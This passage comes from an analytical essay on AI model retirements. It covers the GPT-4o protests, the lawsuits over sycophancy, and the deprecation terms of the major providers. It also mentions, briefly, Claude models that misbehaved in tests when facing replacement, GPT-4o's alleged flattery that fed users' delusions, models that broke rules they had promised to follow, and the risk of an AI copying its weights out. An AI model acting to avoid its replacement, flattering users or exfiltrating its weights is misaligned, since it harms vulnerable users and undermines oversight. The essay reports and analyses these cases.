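Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, received the code for productivity, so the 13% classed as instrumental is not the share of people who needed GPT-4o for their jobs. Going by the published counts, at least 136 of the 192 instrumental posts qualified only through a code called "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, validated and understood. Many of those posts might fit better under manner or relationship.

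The 27% also depends on which posts count as relational. The relational group has 402 posts, but 489 (33%) were coded as treating the model as more than a tool, so some of those must fall outside the group. Including them all would have raised the relational share to at least 33%.

Lai attributes the campaign to both these attachments and the loss of choice. Users could no longer select GPT-4o, and those who saw their companion as inseparable from it could not take the relationship to a competitor, so they could only complain to OpenAI. She draws on the theory of psychological reactance, which holds that people try to regain a freedom they feel someone has taken away. On this account, people who missed GPT-4o began to demand a right to choose because OpenAI had forced the change.

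To test this, Lai used lists of words to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (words such as "forced"). She used other lists to detect two kinds of protest, one about rights and the other about grief or betrayal. Of the posts that explicitly described a lost choice (a score of 2 or 3), 30.6% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The language of grief or betrayal was about equally common in both groups.

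That doubling depends entirely on 16 posts. Rights language appeared in 51.6% of the 31 posts that scored 3, but in 14.6% of the 41 that scored 2, which is no more than in posts with lower scores. In some of those 16 posts, the same words may also have counted as both coercive and rights language. Lai intended the two lists to be separate, but her examples of coercive language include "removed without consent", and her examples of rights language include "consent".

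The word lists also found only about 12% of the posts that human readers judged to describe an explicit loss of choice. The readers had scored all 1,482 posts, so repeating the test with their scores would have been more convincing. Lai presents the result as an association and treats the jump at the highest score as suggestive. In her abstract, she goes further and calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" that turned individual grievances into a collective protest.

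Her account is still plausible, because the users' own words support it. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Events in 2026 also fit. OpenAI gave notice of the second removal but again left users no way to keep the model, and Wu's count of posts reached its highest level around the retirement. By then, however, the campaign was six months old and better organised, which could explain the higher peak without reactance.

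### What later studies found

Wu collected a much larger set of #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories Wu had defined. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
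|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public benefit and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Of the posts in Wu's study that included a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to be held to account and 42% for access to be restored or kept. Only 1% called for compensation or a similar remedy. The exact percentages are provisional. So far, one person has checked the classification of reasons on 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, and nobody has completed the same checks for demands.

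The share of posts about attachment depends heavily on whose posts a researcher collects. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) classified 150 posts from the same August and found emotional dependency or attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. These figures don't show how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users, since people who didn't care had little reason to post.

There is less evidence about how the removal affected people's wellbeing. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, and cites GPT-4o's first removal as an example of the problem. It compares the language of Reddit posts before and after such events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief increased immediately. Several of these increases were larger when the change cut off more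 of what had sustained the relationship, or when the company did less to help people through it.

These results give companies good reason to be careful, but they don't show how many people became ill. Distressed users may post more after a change while contented ones stay away, which would raise the average even if nobody's health had worsened. Do and colleagues also included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, except for shutdowns and complete losses of access. The average effect of an ordinary update is therefore probably smaller.

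Researchers disagree about how to describe the distress. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that the distress may be an expected response to losing a source of support, and so a matter of consumer protection, though the paper also discusses withdrawal and addiction. Deciding between these descriptions would take interviews or health measurements from the same people before and after a model is removed, which public posts can't provide.

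*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had "lost their empathy" by giving GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini 14 emotionally difficult conversations and scoring 2,100 replies. The empathy scores did not differ significantly between models (p = 0.115). However, GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models offered to ChatGPT users, and the scripted conversations lacked the history users had with GPT-4o. Users may still have noticed a real difference, but the result suggests that they may have been missing something other than empathy, such as agreement, familiarity or a turn of phrase.

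### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI argued that hardly anyone would miss GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it, but the company had already made the model harder to choose. By January 2026, users had to pay at least $20 a month and pick GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat. OpenAI had also been switching some emotional conversations to other models, which gave the people most attached to GPT-4o a reason to give up on it.

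The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's share among people who could select it, if "users" includes those on the free plan, who could not. If 5% of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. OpenAI's notice doesn't give the share among paying users, which would have been more informative.

The number of people this percentage represents is just as uncertain. It would be 800,000 if ChatGPT had 800 million users, or 700,000 based on the 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025. But OpenAI described daily use, and fewer people open ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week. If 400 million people used ChatGPT each day, the number would be 400,000. However, most daily counts would miss people who used GPT-4o only every few days, so more people could have relied on it than any single day's total. The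 Wall Street Journal's "hundreds of thousands" is about as precise as the published information allows.

GPT-4o's earlier popularity is also weak evidence, because most people who used it before August 2025 had accepted the default. Its fall to 0.1% shows that the vast majority were willing to use another model, or at least didn't go out of their way to avoid one. This supports OpenAI's case, but a small share of a very large service can still be a lot of people, and those who stayed with GPT-4o had gone to some trouble to do so.

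### The same complaints about GPT-5.6

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December in favour of GPT-6.2. This time it gave about a month's notice and said it would usually retire models "two generations back" to free computing capacity, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

Users described all three kinds of loss again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6. Some thought GPT-6 summarised too much and called GPT-5.6 the last great writing model. One said that no newer model was usable for cybersecurity research. Others described GPT-5.6 as a creative partner or compared its retirement to losing a friend, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発*. On Reddit, users proposed that OpenAI keep old models available with a usage limit or for an extra charge.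 They argued that moving their documents and settings would not reproduce the rhythm of conversation they were used to.

The protest over GPT-5.6 seems to have been much smaller than the one over GPT-4o. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) reported hundreds of posts across X and Reddit, mostly about writing and particular tasks, while Lai had found nearly 1,500 in English on X alone during nine days of August 2025. The comparison is rough because the Infobae figure is a journalist's impression rather than a count, and the GPT-5.6 posts had no equally prominent hashtag to search for. The reaction could have been smaller because GPT-5.6 had far less time than GPT-4o to become part of people's lives, or because its users had a month to try the replacement.

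### The case for retiring GPT-4o

The first argument for retiring GPT-4o is that it was sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the especially sycophantic update of April 2025, but the March version it restored was still sycophantic, according to the Journal's article in To Vima. Kirgis and colleagues' October tests support this, since GPT-4o behaved far worse than GPT-5 through the API. A defender of GPT-4o could reply that the tests simulated a user with delusions or conspiracy theories, while most people wanted help with ordinary tasks such as writing an email.

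The next premise is that the flattery seriously harmed people. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. One plaintiff, Alan Brooks, said that ChatGPT had been a useful resource for more than two years before it changed without warning and drew him into delusions. Like the protesters' complaints, his is partly about a model change, but he objects to what the new behaviour did to him.

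A San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases in early 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which reproduces the order. The Journal reported 13. The plaintiffs' lawyers described eight cases in their motion, five of which claimed wrongful death.

More suits followed, including three private ones that IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported in October. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The attorneys general accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Their suits are about ChatGPT in general, so they can't all be counted as evidence against GPT-4o.

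These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in August 2025. It attributed his death at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A federal judge allowed another case to continue in April 2026, but he was deciding whether it duplicated a state court suit, not whether GPT-4o had caused the deaths, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

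Causation will be hard to prove, as the media scholar John Wihbey points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*. Courts must also decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", and product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

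A victims' group, the Human Line Project, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has compiled involve GPT-4o. GPT-4o would probably account for most cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models, because it was the default in the most popular chatbot for well over a year. A fair comparison would need the number of cases per million hours of conversation with each model.

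The last premise is that keeping an old model available is costly, and OpenAI gave reasons of this kind in January and November. If cost were the only obstacle, charging extra for the old model, as proposed on Reddit, would be a good answer. But it wouldn't address the safety argument, because it would let people pay more for a model that harms some of them.

OpenAI's public and private reasons also differed. In its January notice, OpenAI cited low usage and better replacements but did not mention harm. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials said in internal meetings they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Users who read only the notice could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was removing a harmless product to save money. If OpenAI had stated the risk openly, users could have examined that reason, although the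 statement might also have helped the plaintiffs in court.

### The case for keeping it

Supporters of GPT-4o argue that OpenAI had encouraged them to rely on it. The company trained updates to the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, and people at OpenAI credited the model with helping to increase the number of daily users. After the August protest, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying users. Altman's promise in October gave those users a reason to stay, even with the words "at least for now". He didn't commit to a date, so the promise doesn't establish a right to permanent access, but it does support a claim to more than the fifteen days' warning they got three months later.

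Another objection is that adults should be free to choose the model. In its retirement notice, OpenAI endorsed "the principle of treating adults like adults", and a person may decide that a warm, flattering companion is worth having. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. When OpenAI removed the model for everyone, he lost it because of what it may have done to others.

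This premise is weaker when the product affects the judgement of the person choosing it. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a delusion will probably want to keep the chatbot. Other people can be hurt too. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Estrella's account and the plaintiffs' accounts can all be true, and nobody has published figures showing how many people GPT-4o helped for each one it harmed.

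The complaint about notice is better supported. Platformer recommended giving people at least several months to try other models, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice for the API models it retired in October 2026. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among those who were more attached.

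OpenAI could have announced an end date for GPT-4o when it restored the model in August, then spent the next six months helping people to leave. Longer notice would have prolonged any danger the model posed, but OpenAI is in a poor position to use this argument because it kept the model available for those six months anyway.

Finally, supporters say that the replacements didn't serve them. OpenAI responded with a friendlier GPT-5.2 and controls for tone, and most users switched. Neither fact shows whether the new models suit a particular person, just as a company can't tell from a higher average score whether its own claims will still go through. Part of what people wanted back may also have been GPT-4o's tendency to agree with them, which OpenAI had good reason not to reproduce. A fair test would let GPT-4o's users compare the models without knowing which was which, in conversations long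 enough to show each model's manner.

The evidence of harm was serious enough to justify ending general access before any court had reached a verdict, but it doesn't justify OpenAI giving only two weeks' notice and leaving the main safety concern out of its explanation.

### An agent shared by a team

One reason for the protests, the loss of a working tool, applies fully to workplace agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT and its work products on 14 October. It advised organisations to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol and update their custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию* (2026). An organisation that followed this advice has to do the work again by 23 December, ten weeks after the first deadline. It could have avoided both changes by running its agents through the API, where the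 October retirement didn't apply.

Wu notes that large organisations can protect themselves with contracts and technical staff, while individuals and small firms usually can't. But that protection doesn't automatically extend to the employees who use the agent. They never chose the model, and when their company replaces it, they are in much the same position as ChatGPT's users were when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. If Lai is right about the effect of a forced change, asking employees beforehand may prevent some resentment, even when the company can't keep the old model.

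An assistant's manner matters in a team too, but people may react to it differently. One employee might find the new expenses assistant efficient while another finds it rude, so choosing a tone that suits everyone is harder for a company than choosing one for yourself is for a single user. The company can adjust the persona file after hearing from several people, not just the one who complains most.

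People are less likely to grieve for an assistant that checks receipts, but a manager shouldn't assume that nobody will. An employee who works alone at night may have talked to a shared agent every day for a year. The company can announce the date to everyone, let people save what they are allowed to keep, and give them someone to talk to about the change. It doesn't need to keep an old model running for that employee, and it shouldn't search private conversations to find out who is attached.

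A company could also see a figure like the 0.1%. Suppose it makes a new model the default but leaves the old one in a menu for a month, and only two of its 300 employees go back to it. Someone should ask those two why before the company removes the old model. One may just dislike change, but the other may be the only person who handles claims from Lisbon and may need the old model to do it.

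## What developers promise when they retire a model

A company can keep offering an old model only while the provider still serves it. Once the provider decides to stop, customers depend largely on its voluntary promises. The provider may promise notice, a recommended replacement, or some form of continued access after the retirement date. It may also promise to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) so that somebody could run it again. Anthropic also interviews the model about its retirement and records any preferences it expresses.

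A contract term is binding because the customer can enforce it, while a stated policy is weaker because the company can change it by editing a web page. The table compares the three largest providers' promises as of early December 2026. "Absent" means the company's deprecation pages contain no such promise.

| Promise | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Policy: at least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Policy: at least 60 days for publicly released models | Policy: notice in advance, with no minimum |
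| Replacement | Policy: names one | Policy: names one | Policy: names one, and often sends requests to it automatically |
| Continued access | No general promise, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity | No general promise, with an exception for Claude Opus 3 | Absent |
| Preserved weights | Absent | Policy: every publicly released model, for at least as long as the company exists | Absent |
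| A hearing for the model | Absent | Policy: an interview and a report, with no commitment to act on the answers | Absent |
| Nearest binding term | The customer may leave if an update materially reduces functionality | 30 days' notice before Anthropic ends the whole contract for convenience | In some Google Cloud contracts, 12 months' notice before a service ends, unless a similar one replaces it |

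### Notice periods and retirement dates

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, 61 days later. On 23 November it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would follow on 22 January 2027, 60 days later, a period that includes the Christmas holidays. Users of some earlier models got more notice, including 189 days for Opus 3 and 114 for Sonnet 3.7, but every retirement date Anthropic has set since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice.

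That's too short for a careful swap. If the expenses company spends two weeks updating its tests and reviewing the results, three weeks running the new model alongside the old one, and four weeks giving the new model a small share of real claims, the swap takes 63 days, so the company would have to start before Anthropic's email arrives.

Anthropic lists the earliest date on which it might retire each active model. For recent models, that date is a year after launch, though Anthropic calls the dates tentative. Sonnet 5.5, the recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5, should remain available until at least 28 September 2027.

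The replacement a developer recommends isn't always the one that will stay available longest. Anthropic still directs users of the retired Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, whose earliest retirement date passed on 15 October 2026. Anthropic could announce its retirement at any time, while Haiku 5.5 should stay available until at least 7 October 2027.

How often would an agent kept for three years change model? Suppose each model lasts L months from release to retirement. If the operator adopts it a months after its release and leaves it m months before its retirement, the model serves the agent for L − a − m months. Over T months, the number of changes is

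⌈T / (L − a − m)⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Going by the date in its name, Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. An operator who adopts such models on the day of release and keeps each until its last day changes model twice in 36 months. Another operator might wait three months to see how a new model performs and leave a month before the deadline. That operator gets only ten months from each model and changes three times. Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months by the same measure, and at that rate the cautious operator changes four times.

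The expenses assistant has already had to change models twice because of retirements. If it now runs on Sonnet 5.5, it could have to change again just before its three years end in December 2027.

OpenAI gives developers more time. It is due to shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 pro, o3 and o3-pro on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after announcing the shutdown. It recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in place of GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months by then, so customers will have had notice for more than a third of that time. A program can also look up a model's shutdown date through the API, which is safer than relying on someone to read the emails.

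OpenAI also scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for evaluating models, to close on 30 November, and it recommends Promptfoo instead. Customers who kept a regression suite in the dashboard had to move it by then, eleven days before the scheduled retirement of the models it was meant to help replace.

OpenAI also seems to have given less notice than its own policy requires. On 14 October, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions in January 2027, three months later. These look like generally available models, which should get at least six months' notice. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cites neither in its listing. It may count these models in another category.

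The minimum periods cover the API, so they didn't protect people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT and got fifteen days.

### Google's automatic routing

Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown dates for models, and Google promises to communicate the exact dates in advance. More recently, Google has often kept the old model's name working but answered requests to it with a different model.

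On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after making it generally available, and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 13 October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model. On 1 December, it announced that requests for Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

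On 18 September, Google told existing users of the older Gemini 2.5 models that it would keep serving the models "until further notice". It gave that notice 45 days later, on 2 November. Releasebot reports that from 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash went to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the new models' prices.

Customers who planned ahead could have prepared for the wrong model. In June, Google was recommending a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro in production had asked on Google's forum which stable models would replace them, because the newer models available were still previews (*Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*).

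Automatic routing is convenient for an agent that answers simple questions, since the agent keeps working while its operator adjusts to the change. It is more dangerous for the expenses assistant. If the API returned an error on Friday, no report would go out and somebody would probably notice. With routing, the report would arrive on time, but a model nobody at the company had tested would determine who gets paid.

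Routing also doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep working. Google warned that the models replacing Gemini 2.5 no longer accept sampling settings or prefilled replies, so a program that depends on either may still break. Argon and Carbon have the same API and prices, but Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks. Google therefore told developers to review their output limits and timeouts before 15 December.

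An operator who chose a fixed Gemini name to avoid unexpected changes should now treat it more like an alias and watch the release notes. Retirement of the same model may work differently on Google's cloud platform, where Google says a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

### What a customer can enforce

Developers promise much less in their contracts than in their policies. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI must email a customer if an update materially reduces the functionality of its services. The customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice that it is leaving. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the same right in the 2026 version.

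A customer would first have to show that losing one model is a material reduction even though OpenAI offers a newer one. If it succeeded, the remedy would be to leave OpenAI altogether, which doesn't help a customer who wants to keep using the old model. Leaving might also be expensive, because in the 2025 version any unpaid minimum spending commitment falls due when the agreement ends. There is an exception if the customer ended it "for cause", but leaving over an update may not qualify.

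In the same agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to their documentation in all material respects. Since OpenAI publishes its notice periods on its documentation site, a customer given three months' notice instead of six might argue that OpenAI had broken the warranty. An arbitrator would have to decide whether the warranty covers notice periods. The agreement also caps most claims at the previous twelve months' fees and excludes lost profits.

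Anthropic's separate commercial terms for API customers, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let it end the contract for convenience with 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises before retiring a single model. The terms also let Anthropic end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service, and they exclude liability for any losses that follow from a suspension.

Google's most generous notice terms may not apply to models. Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from Google Cloud agreements that requires Google to give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, or 36 months for a "Key Service". The clause makes an exception if Google replaces the service with a materially similar one. Google could argue that the Gemini service continues when one model is retired, or that the next Gemini model is materially similar.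 Google Cloud describes its deprecation policy for Gemini products as applying only to features and services.

A large customer can try to negotiate a contract that names a model and an end date. A firm the size of the expenses company will more likely have to accept the standard terms, so it should plan on getting no more than the published notice period.

### Anthropic's preserved weights and retirement interviews

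In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that have significant internal use from that date on.

Anthropic gave two reasons for these promises besides the drawbacks of retirement for users and researchers. One, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects. The other is safety, because some Claude models misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic thinks it can reduce this risk partly through training and partly by handling real retirements in ways that models are less likely to find concerning.

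Preserving a model's weights is cheap compared with serving it. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Serving the same model takes expensive chips, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models.

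Anthropic also promised to interview each model when deprecating it. Staff ask about the model's development, use and deployment, and take particular care to record any preferences about future models. The company keeps the transcripts with its own analysis in a post-deployment report, but it doesn't promise to act on the model's preferences.

Anthropic first tried these interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6, a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The expenses assistant started on this model. Its answers were generally neutral about its retirement, but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a trial support page for people changing models.

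Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company kept the model available to all paying users of its Claude app, and to API customers who request it. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers, including its own staff, found its character compelling. It encouraged anyone who would find the model valuable to apply for API access, which it said it would grant liberally. A long-running agent could therefore stay on Opus 3 after its retirement, but Anthropic did not say how long it would keep the model running.

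In the interview, Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with retirement and that it hoped its "spark" would survive in future models. When asked for its preferences, it expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed.

Anthropic planned to publish a weekly essay by Opus 3 for at least three months. Staff review the essays and post them unedited, with a high bar for vetoing any. They also planned to vary the prompts, for example by including past essays or recent news. Anthropic concedes that the project may sound whimsical, but describes it as an attempt to take the model's preferences seriously.

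### Objections to the preservation promises

Storing a retired model's weights doesn't help users while nobody can run them. An operator whose agent ran on Sonnet 4.5 got the same error on 1 December whether Anthropic had stored the weights or deleted them. Storage does leave Anthropic able to bring a model back, which it hopes to do for past models at some point, and its treatment of Opus 3 makes this more credible. But Anthropic has retired seven more models since Opus 3 and lists all of them as unavailable, so users of an ordinary model have little reason to expect the same treatment.

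Weights alone may not be enough to recover the model people remember. Running them takes compatible software and hardware, and Anthropic would also need to preserve the model's standing instructions and filters for future users to recognise it.

The interviews have a different problem, since they may record what training taught the model to answer. Anthropic has said that it addresses shutdown avoidance partly by training models to relate to retirement more positively, so a later model's calm answers about its own retirement could result from that training. Anthropic also warns that the context can bias the answers, as can how much the model trusts the company or believes the interview is genuine. The blog is similarly weak evidence of what a model prefers, because Anthropic proposed it and language models tend to agree with what people propose.

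A defender can reply that an attitude isn't fake just because training produced it. People's preferences still count even though many come from their upbringing. This reply works only if the model has preferences in some morally relevant sense, which nobody has established. Meanwhile, interviewers could at least check whether the model's answers are stable by repeating the questions in separate sessions, offering alternatives to the blog, and seeing whether it still chooses the blog when they sound doubtful. Kang and colleagues' models all promised to follow the rules, but some then broke them, so it would help to test choices as well as statements.

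The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. If the company went bankrupt or another firm bought it, someone else might control the weights. The words "at minimum" leave room for a longer commitment, but they don't specify who would look after the weights. Anthropic could reduce this risk by depositing encrypted copies with an independent archive and agreeing in advance who could open them. The archive would need security strong enough to protect a valuable and possibly dangerous model.

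Haggstrom, a critic more worried about safety, thinks Anthropic may have promised too much. In *On model weight preservation*, he accepts that users and researchers have reasons to want old models kept, and that the possibility of AI welfare calls for some precaution. But he rejects preserving weights to stop models from misbehaving. He argues that if people adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise become dangerous, they should not have developed and deployed that AI.

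This is a good argument against relying on the promise for safety. Anthropic's commitment came with no test showing that it improves models' behavior, and it could do so only if a model learned of the promise and believed it. But the argument doesn't show that the promise is harmful. A company that has already deployed such a model may reasonably take an easy precaution while it works on better training.

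Haggstrom also imagines Anthropic discovering after release that a model is extremely good at something like building biological weapons. The company would need to shut the model down quickly, and he thinks keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless because someone might steal them or an AI might copy them out. A reader of his essay suggested storing such weights offline, where safety researchers could study them for a limited time before deleting them.

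Storing the model offline would avoid much of the risk. Deleting it would also achieve little if the company's newer models had the same ability, as they often would. Still, Haggstrom is right that the commitment has no stated exception for a model too dangerous to keep. Anthropic could add a narrow exception that requires an outside body to confirm the danger, though any exception would make the promise less reassuring to the people, and perhaps the models, it is meant for.

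### Withdrawals outside the retirement schedule

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The US government had ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time without specific details of the security concern. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it restored access through its own platforms on 1 July.

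The 60-day policy didn't protect customers here, because it covers only retirements and a government order overrides it anyway. The contract didn't help either, because it excludes liability for suspensions. Anthropic's other models kept running, so an operator who had tested Fable 5 over those three days and switched an agent to it could go back to the previous model, provided nobody had deleted the old configuration.

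Waiting a few months before adopting a new model would have avoided the problem, but it also means more swaps over three years. An operator who wants new models early should keep the previous model ready as a fallback. A fallback from a second provider gives better protection, since the next order might cover all of one company's models.

The suspension also resembles a mild version of Haggstrom's scenario, because a government raised a security concern about a model just after its release. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 after 19 days because it still had the weights. If it had deleted them on 12 June, the suspension would have been permanent.

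A customer can also lose access to a model that remains available to everyone else. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, after SpaceX bought Cursor. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, eleven weeks later. OpenAI was not retiring the models, so its six-month minimum for retirements didn't apply. The plan put Cursor's users at risk of losing a model because of a dispute they had no part in. They could probably get the same model from OpenAI directly, but they would have to change any workflow they had built inside Cursor. In April, Anthropic had similarly changed what OpenClaw users' subscriptions covered while leaving the models in service.

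Because the retirement page gives only part of the answer, an operator who rents an agent from another company should also ask which provider supplies the model and what happens if that arrangement ends.

### Whether inviting reliance creates a duty

Providers encourage people to build things that outlast a model. They sell agents with memory and scheduled work, advertise a model's personality, and recommend models for business use. They know that replacing the model can break these arrangements, and customers can't prevent this because they don't have the weights. Someone who invites others to rely on their support, knowing that those people will lose something when it ends, ought to take reasonable steps to reduce the loss. Providers therefore owe their users help with the change.

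Ordinary cases support the general principle. A landlord who encourages a tenant to open a bakery shouldn't end the lease with a week's notice, even if the lease allows it, but doesn't have to provide the premises forever. Similarly, the argument supports a duty to give users time and information, and perhaps a period in which both models are available, but not a right to keep the old model for life.

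Anthropic states that it regularly retires older models and tells developers to test newer ones early, and OpenAI gives similar advice. A provider could therefore argue that it never invited anyone to rely on one model, and that a customer who read this advice can't claim to have expected a model to last for years. This argument is strong against a software company whose engineers read documentation, but much weaker against someone who bought a $20 subscription for a companion they saw advertised, or an employee who never chose the provider. A general warning also can't replace a retirement date, because people still don't know when they will lose the model.

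Cost is the provider's best objection to permanent access. Anthropic lists 18 models that it hasn't retired. If each model costs about the same to keep available, restoring the seven retired since Opus 3 would raise the total cost by about 39%. If Anthropic kept seven models a year that it would otherwise retire, after five years it would be serving 53 models instead of 18. Most people would face higher prices or slower service to support models they don't use.

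By the same estimate, a longer transition is affordable. Keeping seven models a year available for four extra months would mean serving about 2.3 more models at any time, an increase of 13%. A company can also give longer notice without serving a model for longer if it announces the retirement date earlier. It would lose some freedom to change its plans, but OpenAI already accepts that limit for most of its API models. Anthropic could announce retirement dates six months ahead and still retire each model on the day it otherwise would have.

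Users who want an old model for longer could pay extra, as some proposed for GPT-5.6. OpenAI offers a version of this as dedicated capacity, but reserving hardware for one customer will probably be too expensive for a small firm. A provider could instead keep an old model running if enough customers signed up to share it at a higher price.

Safety is a better reason than cost for a fast retirement. An old model may lack protections that the company has since developed, or it may be harming the people who rely on it most, as the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege. A duty to ease the change can't require a company to keep such a model available. It could still require the company to explain the danger, tell people where to get help and let them save their conversations. The company shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as a safety reason, since it could also cite safety to justify a decision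 made to save money. Publishing the evidence would let others check the claim.

How much a provider owes users when it retires a model should depend on what it encouraged and how easily they can protect themselves. By that standard, it owes very little to a developer testing a preview model and more to someone who has talked to a companion every day for two years, although existing policies mostly give API customers the longest notice. Six months' notice seems a reasonable minimum for consumers as well, with exceptions that the company has to explain.

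### Releasing old weights openly

A provider could remove most of the conflict by publishing a model's weights when it retires the model. The provider could stop paying to serve the model, and users could keep running it. Researchers could study a fixed version without asking permission, and the weights would remain available if the company went bankrupt. Google already publishes the weights of a separate family of models, including Gemma 4 in April 2026, but not those of its Gemini models.

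Few individuals could run a large model at home. One with a trillion parameters would need about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for conversations. But hosting companies could run it for thousands of customers at once, and compressed versions would need less memory. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so an operator would have to test the compressed version as carefully as any other replacement.

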